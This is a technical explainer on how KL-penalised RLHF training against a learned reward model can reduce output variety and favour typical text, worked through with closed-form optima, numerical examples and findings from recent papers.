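# How KL-penalised training against a reward model can make language models favour safe, bland text

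## How a language model is trained against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. Further training then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Most RLHF methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

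Together, the score and the penalty can make familiar, inoffensive text more probable and equally suitable alternatives less probable. For example, a model trained this way may answer repeated requests for a joke about coffee with nearly the same joke each time, even though many are possible. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few responses when many good ones exist. The paper also reports that models repeatedly asked to name US states kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas.

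The KL penalty keeps the model close to the original model, the version from before this training. If the original model wrote varied jokes, the penalty alone favours varied jokes. Any blandness that training adds must therefore come from the reward model's score, from the way the score and penalty combine, or from the imperfect algorithm that optimises them.

### Token probabilities and the reference policy

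A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it:

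π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π is the *policy*, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes compound. If training raises the probability of each token in a 50-token response by 10%, the whole response becomes about 117 times as likely.

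Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the best-known description of the full procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples on roughly 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. One copy of the resulting model is frozen as the *reference policy*, π_ref, and another is the starting point for the policy π. The penalty measures how far π has moved from π_ref, so it is zero at the start, when the two are identical.

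### From comparisons to a score

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggle to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, and that comparisons provide almost as much information. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

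To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the chance that one response beats another to depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, gives the usual loss for a pair as −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

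This fit depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations average zero. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater will choose one response over the other. A high score therefore predicts that a response will do well in comparisons, but it does not separately measure how good the response is, or for whom.

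### The objective and the price of departure

The last stage trains the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β is the exchange rate between the two terms, the number of points of score that one unit of divergence costs. The next section solves this objective; the matter here is what the penalty measures.

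KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. For each sample from the policy, the policy's probability is divided by the reference's, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a joke begins "Why did the coffee" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | π_ref | π | log(π/π_ref) | π × log(π/π_ref) |
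|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 |
| go | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4055 | −0.0811 |
| break | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6931 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to 0.085 nats. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty for moving from the reference probabilities to the new ones subtracts 0.0085 points from the expected reward.

The divergence affects variety because it penalises a policy much less for dropping alternatives to the reference's favourite continuation than for settling on a rare one. A policy that drops "go" and "break" and always continues with "file", to which the reference gives a probability of 0.5, has a divergence of log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. A policy that always produces a continuation to which the reference gives a probability of 1% has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, more than six times as much. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general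 point that this direction of KL divergence heavily penalises a model that places probability where the reference placed little. Both policies are still penalised relative to the reference itself, which keeps "go" and "break" and has a divergence of zero.

In practice nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training algorithms estimate the divergence from samples. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, and the penalty splits accordingly into one charge per token:

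charge at token t = β × log(π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens))

In the example, with β at 0.1, sampling "file" incurs a penalty of 0.034 points, while sampling "break" adds 0.069 points to the reward because the policy now gives that token a lower probability than the reference did. The penalty can be negative for individual tokens, but its average over the policy's samples is never below zero. The reward model, by contrast, scores the finished response, so training has to divide credit or blame for a single score among all the tokens that led to it.

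*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of adding the per-token KL penalty to training. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as InstructGPT's algorithm did, gives the right gradient on average when the samples come from the current policy. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss function gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β. The popular algorithm GRPO puts a different estimator into the loss. Its gradient is also biased, although training with it was stable in the paper's experiments on mathematics problems. Training described as KL-penalised may therefore optimise something other than the objective above.

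Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near text on which the reward model's scores are valid, which limits over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after quality stops improving. In their task of continuing stories in a given style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities the raters had not been asked to judge. Finally, it acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy's choices spread out, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the penalty only makes text more uniform.

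Ziegler and colleagues sometimes varied β during training to hold the divergence near a target. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes a return to small fixed values, such as 0.05 in one current open-source training library. At that value, always giving the 1% continuation would incur a penalty of 0.23 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a response with a lead of 0.23 wins 56% of comparisons, so over a short stretch of text a modest preference among raters is enough to outweigh the penalty.

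Many recipes for training models on reasoning and tool use have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert's examples are the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The rewards in such training often come from a program that checks the answer, and these rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned score. The penalty was still standard in 2026 for training on human preferences, so an explanation of blandness that depends on it applies there, but not to every kind of reinforcement learning.

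### Low-risk tokens

This training could be described as favouring "low-risk tokens", though that is not an established technical term. A low-risk token here is one that has a high probability under the reference policy and leads to text few raters object to. The definition combines two kinds of risk that have different sources, and a token can carry one without the other.

A token can be risky because the reference policy gives it a low probability in its context. The KL penalty applies to this risk as soon as the token is sampled. A token can also be risky because it leads to responses that some raters dislike. This second risk affects only the score of the finished text, and only to the extent that the reward model has learned to predict that dislike.

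An unusual but harmless metaphor is risky only in the first sense, because the reference policy gives it a low probability. A swear word in a transcript of an argument, or a crude stereotype in a joke, may be likely under the reference policy and so risky only in the second sense. The KL penalty discourages the metaphor but helps preserve the swear word. Whether training favours safe text thus depends on the reference policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) makes a similar point about bias, noting that a model pretrained on internet text is a convenient starting point, but that the prejudices in that text can persist through the whole procedure.

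### Four things that pass for blandness

Complaints about bland models mix together at least four outcomes: typical wording, low variety, hedging and refusal. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A response has typical wording if it is close to what one would expect for the prompt, and a common measure of this is its probability under a pretrained model. Low variety can only be seen by comparing many responses to the same prompt. A model that tells the same bizarre joke every time has low variety but untypical wording. Definitions in the literature do not always separate low variety from typical wording. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as over-concentration around the dominant modes of the training data, so its definition includes typicality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests only for variety, counting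 a model as collapsed if its outputs resemble one another more than the outputs of the target distribution do. By that test, some models are instead too diverse, depending on the model and the dataset.

Low variety is sometimes desirable. Casper and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question to which an assistant assigns a 90% chance of "yes" being correct. Users are better served if it always replies "probably" than if nine replies in ten are "yes" and the tenth is "no".

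That assistant is also hedging, in this case accurately. Hedging means qualifying a claim or declining to commit to one, and it becomes a defect when the facts are clear. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their labelling instructions caused this kind of answer, because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The reward model may then have learned to give hedging a high score whether or not it was warranted.

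The InstructGPT model that hedged about pumpkins usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, because the contractors who labelled its training data had put helpfulness first. One round of training produced too much hedging and too little refusal, which would be surprising if both were the same retreat to safety.

### Two ways a preference can be uncertain

The pull towards safe text is supposed to be strongest where preferences are uncertain. Preferences can be uncertain because raters disagree (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the reward model poorly estimates what raters would say, even if the raters agree (epistemic uncertainty).

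Raters often disagree about which text is best. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In earlier experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters chose the best of four texts, so guessing would produce agreement 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another in about 60% of cases, but with the hired labellers in only 38% on one task and 46% on another. Casper and colleagues note that standard methods treat such differences as noise around a single shared preference.

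The reward model's own error is separate from disagreement among raters, and more data can reduce it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several reward models with identical configurations and found that their scores varied widely. Since the set-up was the same each time, the differences arise because a limited set of comparisons, typically hundreds of thousands of pairs, only loosely determines the score for any particular text, and not because raters disagreed.

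A reward model gives each response a single score, so two responses can tie for different reasons. Suppose two coffee jokes receive equal scores. Every rater may be indifferent between them, or half the raters may love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. The training data may also have contained nothing like either joke, in which case the tie is an accident of the fit. In each case, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first joke. The raw data would not always show which explanation is correct, because most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller.

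Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, observe that an ordinary reward model of this type does not provide a measure of its own uncertainty. The standard objective could not use one anyway, because r enters it as a single number. The objective therefore does not penalise responses for dividing raters or for having scores that are guesswork, and a response whose score is too high by accident gains as much probability as one that deserves the same score.

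## What the KL-penalised objective asks for

The objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution, which gives each response's probability in terms of its score and its probability under the reference policy. Training only approximates this solution, but we can use it to separate the blandness that the objective itself produces from the blandness caused by poor optimisation.

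### The exact optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results add up to one. This gives a new distribution, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this expression replaces r in the objective, the reference terms cancel:

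J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only at π = π*, so J is highest only there. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, derive the same formula by setting the derivatives of J to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

The last equation also means that maximising the objective is the same as moving the policy towards a fixed target, π*. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their analysis on this equivalence. They ask what the policy would look like if training succeeded completely, and whether its outputs would be varied.

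### The odds between a bland answer and a distinctive one

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Comparing two responses does not require it, since dividing one probability by the other cancels it:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The first term on the right is the log-odds under the reference policy, and the second is the difference in score divided by β. Suppose the reference policy gives a bland answer a probability of 0.20 and a distinctive one 0.02, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the bland answer. If the two have equal scores, the second term is zero and the odds stay at 10 to 1 at every β. For the two to be equally probable, the distinctive answer must score β × ln 10 higher, which is 1.15 points at β = 0.5 and 0.23 points at β = 0.1. The table gives the more probable answer and its odds.

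| Score lead of the distinctive answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bland, 10 to 1 | bland, 10 to 1 | bland, 10 to 1 |
| 0.23 | bland, 6 to 1 | level | distinctive, 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | bland, 4 to 1 | distinctive, 15 to 1 | distinctive, 2,200 to 1 |
| 1.15 | level | distinctive, 10,000 to 1 | distinctive, a billion to 1 |

If β is large, the answer that is more likely under the reference model stays more likely even when the distinctive answer scores somewhat higher. A small β shifts nearly all the probability to the distinctive answer, which reduces variety but hardly makes the text bland. The two answers have fairly similar probabilities only within a narrow range of score differences. At β = 0.1, the odds are closer to even than under the reference only if the distinctive answer leads by between 0 and 0.46 points.

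An answer's score lead is the log-odds that a rater prefers it, so the optimal policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If the distinctive answer leads by 0.5, a rater has a 62% chance of picking it, or odds of 1.65 to 1. At β = 1, the policy's odds of giving that answer are 1.65 times the reference model's. At β = 0.1, they are about 150 times the reference model's (1.65 to the tenth power), so a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the policy.

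Few complete responses have a probability as high as 0.20, but the same formula applies to the total probabilities of two groups if all the responses within each group share a score. If all the bland answers to a prompt have one score and all the distinctive ones have another, 0.20 and 0.02 can therefore represent the probabilities of the two styles. The log-odds between two particular long responses under the reference model can be much larger. If one response is less likely by a tenth of a nat per token over 200 tokens, the difference is 20 nats. At β = 0.1, that response needs a score two points higher to become equally likely after training, which is a large enough lead to win 88% of comparisons.

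### Why the penalty alone sharpens nothing

If every response has the same score, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving π* = π_ref. A policy trained on the penalty alone would simply reproduce the reference. This can seem odd, given that the penalty is much larger for adopting a rare continuation than for settling on a common one. Juneja and colleagues split the penalty into two parts that resolve the puzzle:

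−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The first part is a bonus for variety, and the second is a bonus for text that is likely under the reference. On its own, the second part would drive the policy to always give the reference's most probable response. The coffee joke from the previous section, where the reference gave "file", "go" and "break" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows how the two parts balance.

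| Policy | Entropy | Average log π_ref | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1.030 | −1.030 | 0 |
| Always "file" | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| One third each | 1.099 | −1.169 | −0.070 |

Always choosing "file" raises the likelihood term by 0.337 but lowers entropy by 1.030. Spreading the probability equally raises entropy slightly but lowers the likelihood term by twice as much. No policy can beat the reference here, because the sum is the negative of a KL divergence, which cannot rise above zero, and the reference scores exactly zero. Ziegler and colleagues were describing the entropy term when they called the penalty an entropy bonus, while those who blame the penalty for conventional text have the likelihood term in mind.

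The balance holds only while the two parts have equal weight. GX-Chen and colleagues add an entropy bonus of weight η to the objective and find an optimum proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r/(β+η)). With β and η both at 0.1, the optimum uses the square roots of the reference probabilities, so two answers with equal scores finish at 3.2 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Score differences also count for half as much, so poor responses keep more probability too. A reward model that gives extra points to familiar text would shift the balance towards that text, since nothing in the objective offsets those points.

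### The reference as a prior

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, a standard technique for fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that nobody can sample from directly.

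Korbak and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimum is the reference's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. At smaller values of β, the same evidence counts more than once. Suppose one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has 60%. At β = 1, the probability of the first relative to the second rises by a factor of 1.5, as Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.1, it rises by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, as if ten independent judges had each supplied the same evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation offers limited guidance on such settings.

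"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" uses the Bayesian reading to defend the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the score captures human preferences perfectly. With it, the target is a whole distribution, which the paper credits with keeping the original model's fluency and diversity. The paper also describes a filter that only forbids curse words. The posterior gives texts with curse words zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

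In the filter example, preserving the reference's proportions is the desired result. The same property keeps the bland answer 10 times as likely as an equally good distinctive one. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the reference is a trustworthy prior. A language model's probabilities largely reflect how often people write something, which is a reasonable guide to grammar but a poor guide to which of two good jokes is better. Where the scores carry no information, the posterior is the same as the prior, including any blandness.

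### Two routes to a concentrated optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues use the log-odds rule to argue that the correct solution of the objective often has less variety, so variety would be lost even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They identify two causes.

Small differences in score become exponential differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, a score gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. The paper describes that β as commonly used, but it is far below the 0.05 that Lambert gives as a current library setting. At 0.05 the same gap yields a factor of about 7, so the extreme figure applies to training with a very weak penalty. In toy experiments, small policies trained at a low β collapsed onto the highest-scoring option. At a high β they spread probability across the good options better, though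 still imperfectly, but also put more on bad ones.

They also tested the break-even point. One peak had a score of 0.75 and a log-probability under the reference of about −4.05, and the other had a score of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. Under the rule, the preference should switch from the likelier peak to the higher-scoring one as β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

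The other cause is that the objective preserves the reference model's imbalance between responses with equal scores. This bears more directly on blandness, because it doesn't require the reward model to prefer bland text. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the bland answer 20% of the time and the distinctive one 2%. If the remaining 78% belongs to responses that score one point lower than either, then at β = 0.1 the bland answer rises to 91%, the distinctive one rises to 9%, and all the others together fall to 0.016%. The odds between the two good answers are still 10 to 1, but users now see the bland one far more often. Lowering β further removes the remaining inferior responses but leaves the distinctive answer at about 9%.

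GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1 and anything else 0. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up producing only one of the two answers, usually 1, which was more likely under the original model.

The equal-score rule explains only part of the collapse in the experiment. Under the rule, the original odds between 1 and 2 should survive, so the less likely answer should not vanish unless it was already very rare. A run that settled on 2 cannot have followed the rule at all. Most of the collapses went in the direction the theory predicts, but their completeness suggests that the training algorithm also contributed.

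### Why forward KL does not fix it by itself

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's samples instead of the policy's. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL as "mass covering". Switching to forward KL therefore looks like an obvious remedy for lost variety.

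GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook description applies when the fitted distribution is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to stand in for two peaks. A sufficiently flexible distribution can match the target under either divergence. In KL-penalised training, moreover, switching the penalty changes the target itself. With a forward KL penalty the optimum becomes

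π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest score, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal scores have equal denominators, so they keep their reference odds exactly as before. In the example with the two good answers and the inferior remainder, at β = 0.1, the bland answer gets 84%, the distinctive one 8.4% and the remainder 7.6%. The forward penalty has kept more of the low-scoring responses and left the good ones at 10 to 1.

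The forward penalty also doesn't guarantee balance when scores differ. If the distinctive answer in that example scores half a point higher than the bland one, its odds over the bland one are about 23 to 1 under the forward penalty and 15 to 1 under the reverse. The abstract of the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that under common settings both penalties tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

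*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues instead that researchers who train models on checkable answers have concentrated on the reverse KL and largely overlooked other divergences as a way to preserve variety. In its experiments, as Dymetman (2026) reports in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, forward KL and a related divergence improved results whether the model had one attempt at a problem or many.

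Both findings can be right, because the algebra describes the end point of perfect training and real training stops well short of that. A penalty averaged over the reference's samples still includes responses that the policy has nearly stopped producing, which may slow their disappearance. But the algebra shows that the forward penalty does not make an evenly spread policy the goal.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

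Juneja and colleagues offer a proof that the optimal policy cannot collapse onto one response or a few. They were training one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, and wanted to ensure the first did not keep making the same mistake. They argue that if the reference gives every response some probability, the optimum does too, because exp(r/β) is always positive.

The mathematics is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn. The proof rules out probabilities of exactly zero but sets no minimum above zero. In the example above, the inferior responses together fell from 78% of the probability under the reference to 0.016% at the optimum, or about one sample in 6,200. Each still has a positive probability, but a user would almost never see one. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring responses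 as the penalty weight approaches zero.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the penalty in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes, where many pairs of nodes had several valid paths. They measured variety as the number of different correct paths in 100 attempts at the same pair. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, and its variety kept falling afterwards until it produced only one path per pair. With the penalty, the model kept much of its variety but was less accurate on its training pairs, and a heavier penalty strengthened both effects.

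Wang and colleagues call the penalty double-edged. If a valid step is unlikely under the original model, the penalty stops its probability from shrinking to zero, but also from growing large. In their analysis, wherever training can come to rest, each option's probability either follows the exponential formula or is zero. The guarantee that every response keeps some probability therefore applies to the ideal optimum, but training can in principle settle somewhere else.

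Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. The penalty preserves variety compared with training on the score alone, but the score and penalty together often reduce it compared with the reference policy. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and the KL penalty holds it back only with careful tuning. This explanation fits the formula better than the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, which seems to blame the penalty. The penalty itself only keeps equally good responses in the same proportions as in the reference policy, however lopsided those proportions are.

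### When the policy cannot represent the target

So far the policy could be any distribution. A real language model can produce only the distributions that its architecture and parameters allow, and the optimum may not be among them. Dymetman studies this case for a binary reward, which is 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one.

With no penalty, a policy that repeats one valid answer and a policy that produces thousands of them earn the same average binary reward of 1. The KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of the always-valid policy with the smallest divergence from the reference. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches that policy, which is the reference with its invalid responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. A very small β should therefore do the least damage to variety among good answers when the reward is binary.

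The effect of a given β depends heavily on how often the reference's responses are already valid. For 90% of the optimal policy's responses to be valid, β has to be 0.23 if 10% of the reference's responses are valid and 0.45 if half are. If 90% of the reference's responses are already valid, no reward is needed and β is infinite.

The trouble begins when the policy cannot match the filtered reference. Whether the objective ranks one policy above another then depends on

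(difference in validity) − β × (difference in KL divergence from the reference)

As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in validity outweighs any difference in divergence. A policy that memorises one valid answer is easy to represent and almost always valid. Reproducing the right proportions across all valid answers is much harder, because the probabilities at every branching point must combine to give those proportions. If the model can do this only approximately, it will produce some invalid responses, and at a small β the memorised answer scores higher on the objective.

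Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, which gives 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of them. The reference produced a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The policy could base each token only on the one before it, so it could not use the first token when choosing the third. With so few sequences, all the quantities could be calculated exactly.

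| β | Most probable sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.05 | 000 at 99.3% |

The six valid sequences that do not repeat a single token have about 49% of the probability in the filtered reference, but the trained policy gave them almost none. The restricted policy could have matched the filtered reference more closely. At a very small β, it misplaced about 67% of its probability, compared with about 37% for the best policy that Dymetman found within the same restrictions. However, greater variety came with lower validity. A policy fitted using the forward KL to cover the filtered reference as fully as possible produced valid sequences only 39% of the time.

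The surviving sequences were the ones a model with no memory of the first token could get right by copying the previous token. They survived because they were easy to produce reliably, which is different from being likely under the reference. Something similar might favour formulaic text in a large model, but this example cannot establish that. A modern language model is far less restricted than this policy, and Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The result also matters less for a learned preference score, because many responses rarely tie for the top score. At a small β, the exact optimum for such a score is already concentrated on the highest-scoring responses, whether or not the policy can represent it.

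The policy still collapsed when Dymetman removed the restriction by letting it see both earlier tokens, which allowed it to represent the filtered reference exactly. Ordinary gradient training from the reference at a small β ended near a single sequence because the early steps, which rapidly increased validity, moved the policy towards one answer before it could approach the varied optimum. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

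## Why reward models score familiar text higher

The exact optimum keeps equally scored responses at their reference odds, but the scores may not be neutral. If the people who compare responses prefer familiar wording, or the reward model picks up a bias towards it some other way, the bland answer gets a higher score as well as starting with a higher probability under the reference model.

### A bonus for typical text

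Zhang and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, call this preference for familiar text "typicality bias". They take the idea from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters would then favour conventional text over an unusual response that is just as good.

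Zhang and colleagues write the learned score as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's actual usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The log-probability is a proxy for familiarity.

Putting this score into the closed-form optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) = π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

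The noise term cancels because it is the same for every response. The KL penalty contributes one power of π_ref, as before, and the biased score adds another α/β, so the total exponent γ is 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, γ is 2. Training then squares the reference odds between two answers of equal true utility, so 10 to 1 becomes 100 to 1. In the coffee joke, if "file", "go" and "break" led to equally good jokes, "file" would rise from 50% to 66% and "break" would fall from 20% to 11%.

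The bias also changes the effect of β. The table uses an α of 0.1 and reference odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the bland answer.

| β | γ | Odds for the bland answer if true utility ties | Lead in true utility the distinctive answer needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 16 to 1 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 100 to 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 100 billion to 1 | 0.25 |

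When the score also rewards familiarity, lowering β increases a familiar answer's advantage over an equally good distinctive one, instead of leaving it at 10 to 1. To be as likely as the familiar answer, the distinctive one needs a quality lead of at least α × ln 10, or 0.23 points, however low β is. Weakening the penalty therefore cannot remove the reference model's preferences from the policy if the score also reflects them.

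### The evidence from raters

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took correctness as their measure of true utility and formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then computed each response's average log-probability per token under two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used these values in a logistic regression to predict which response in each pair was rated more helpful.

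The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller pretrained models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher likelihood than the other response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred responses may have been likelier because they were better. The preferences in one of the four, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people. This limits what the result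 can show about human taste, although a reward model trained on that dataset would still learn GPT-4's preferences.

The HelpSteer test accounts for correctness but not for other aspects of quality. A factually accurate answer can still be rambling, garbled or incomplete. Garbled text is also improbable, so some of the estimated α may reflect a reasonable dislike of bad writing.

Predictability is hard to separate from quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce pairs of short stories that differed only in predictability. They raised the sampling temperature of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. The stories became much less predictable, by 0.77 nats per token, but also less coherent. In a blind reading of four pairs, the high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence,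 while the ordinary ones all scored 5. One of the less coherent stories described a map showing a river that, according to the next line, had not existed for centuries.

The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Across both methods, they judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs. Eight pairs rated by the two researchers themselves cannot establish how much of α is bias, but they show why matching on correctness may not be enough.

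### Why 0.57 does not belong in the formula

The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, cannot be used directly in γ = 1 + α/β, because the formula multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole response, while the test used the average per token. Using it anyway, with β at 0.1, would give a γ of 6.7 and turn odds of 10 to 1 into 5 million to 1.

For a 200-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. That makes γ about 1.03, so odds of 10 to 1 become about 11 to 1. The conversion also depends on length, so if raters respond to average likelihood, the exponent is different for a 20-token answer than for a 200-token one, and no single γ describes the optimum.

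The bias can matter even though γ is small. The reported odds ratios imply that one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs was about 0.6 nats per token, which corresponds to about 0.35 points of score. Suppose every bland answer to a prompt is more typical than every distinctive one by this amount, and bland answers are initially 10 times as likely as distinctive ones. At β = 0.1, the 0.35-point lead multiplies those odds by about 33, to 330 to 1. This illustration assumes that the whole estimate is bias and that the reward model reproduces it exactly.

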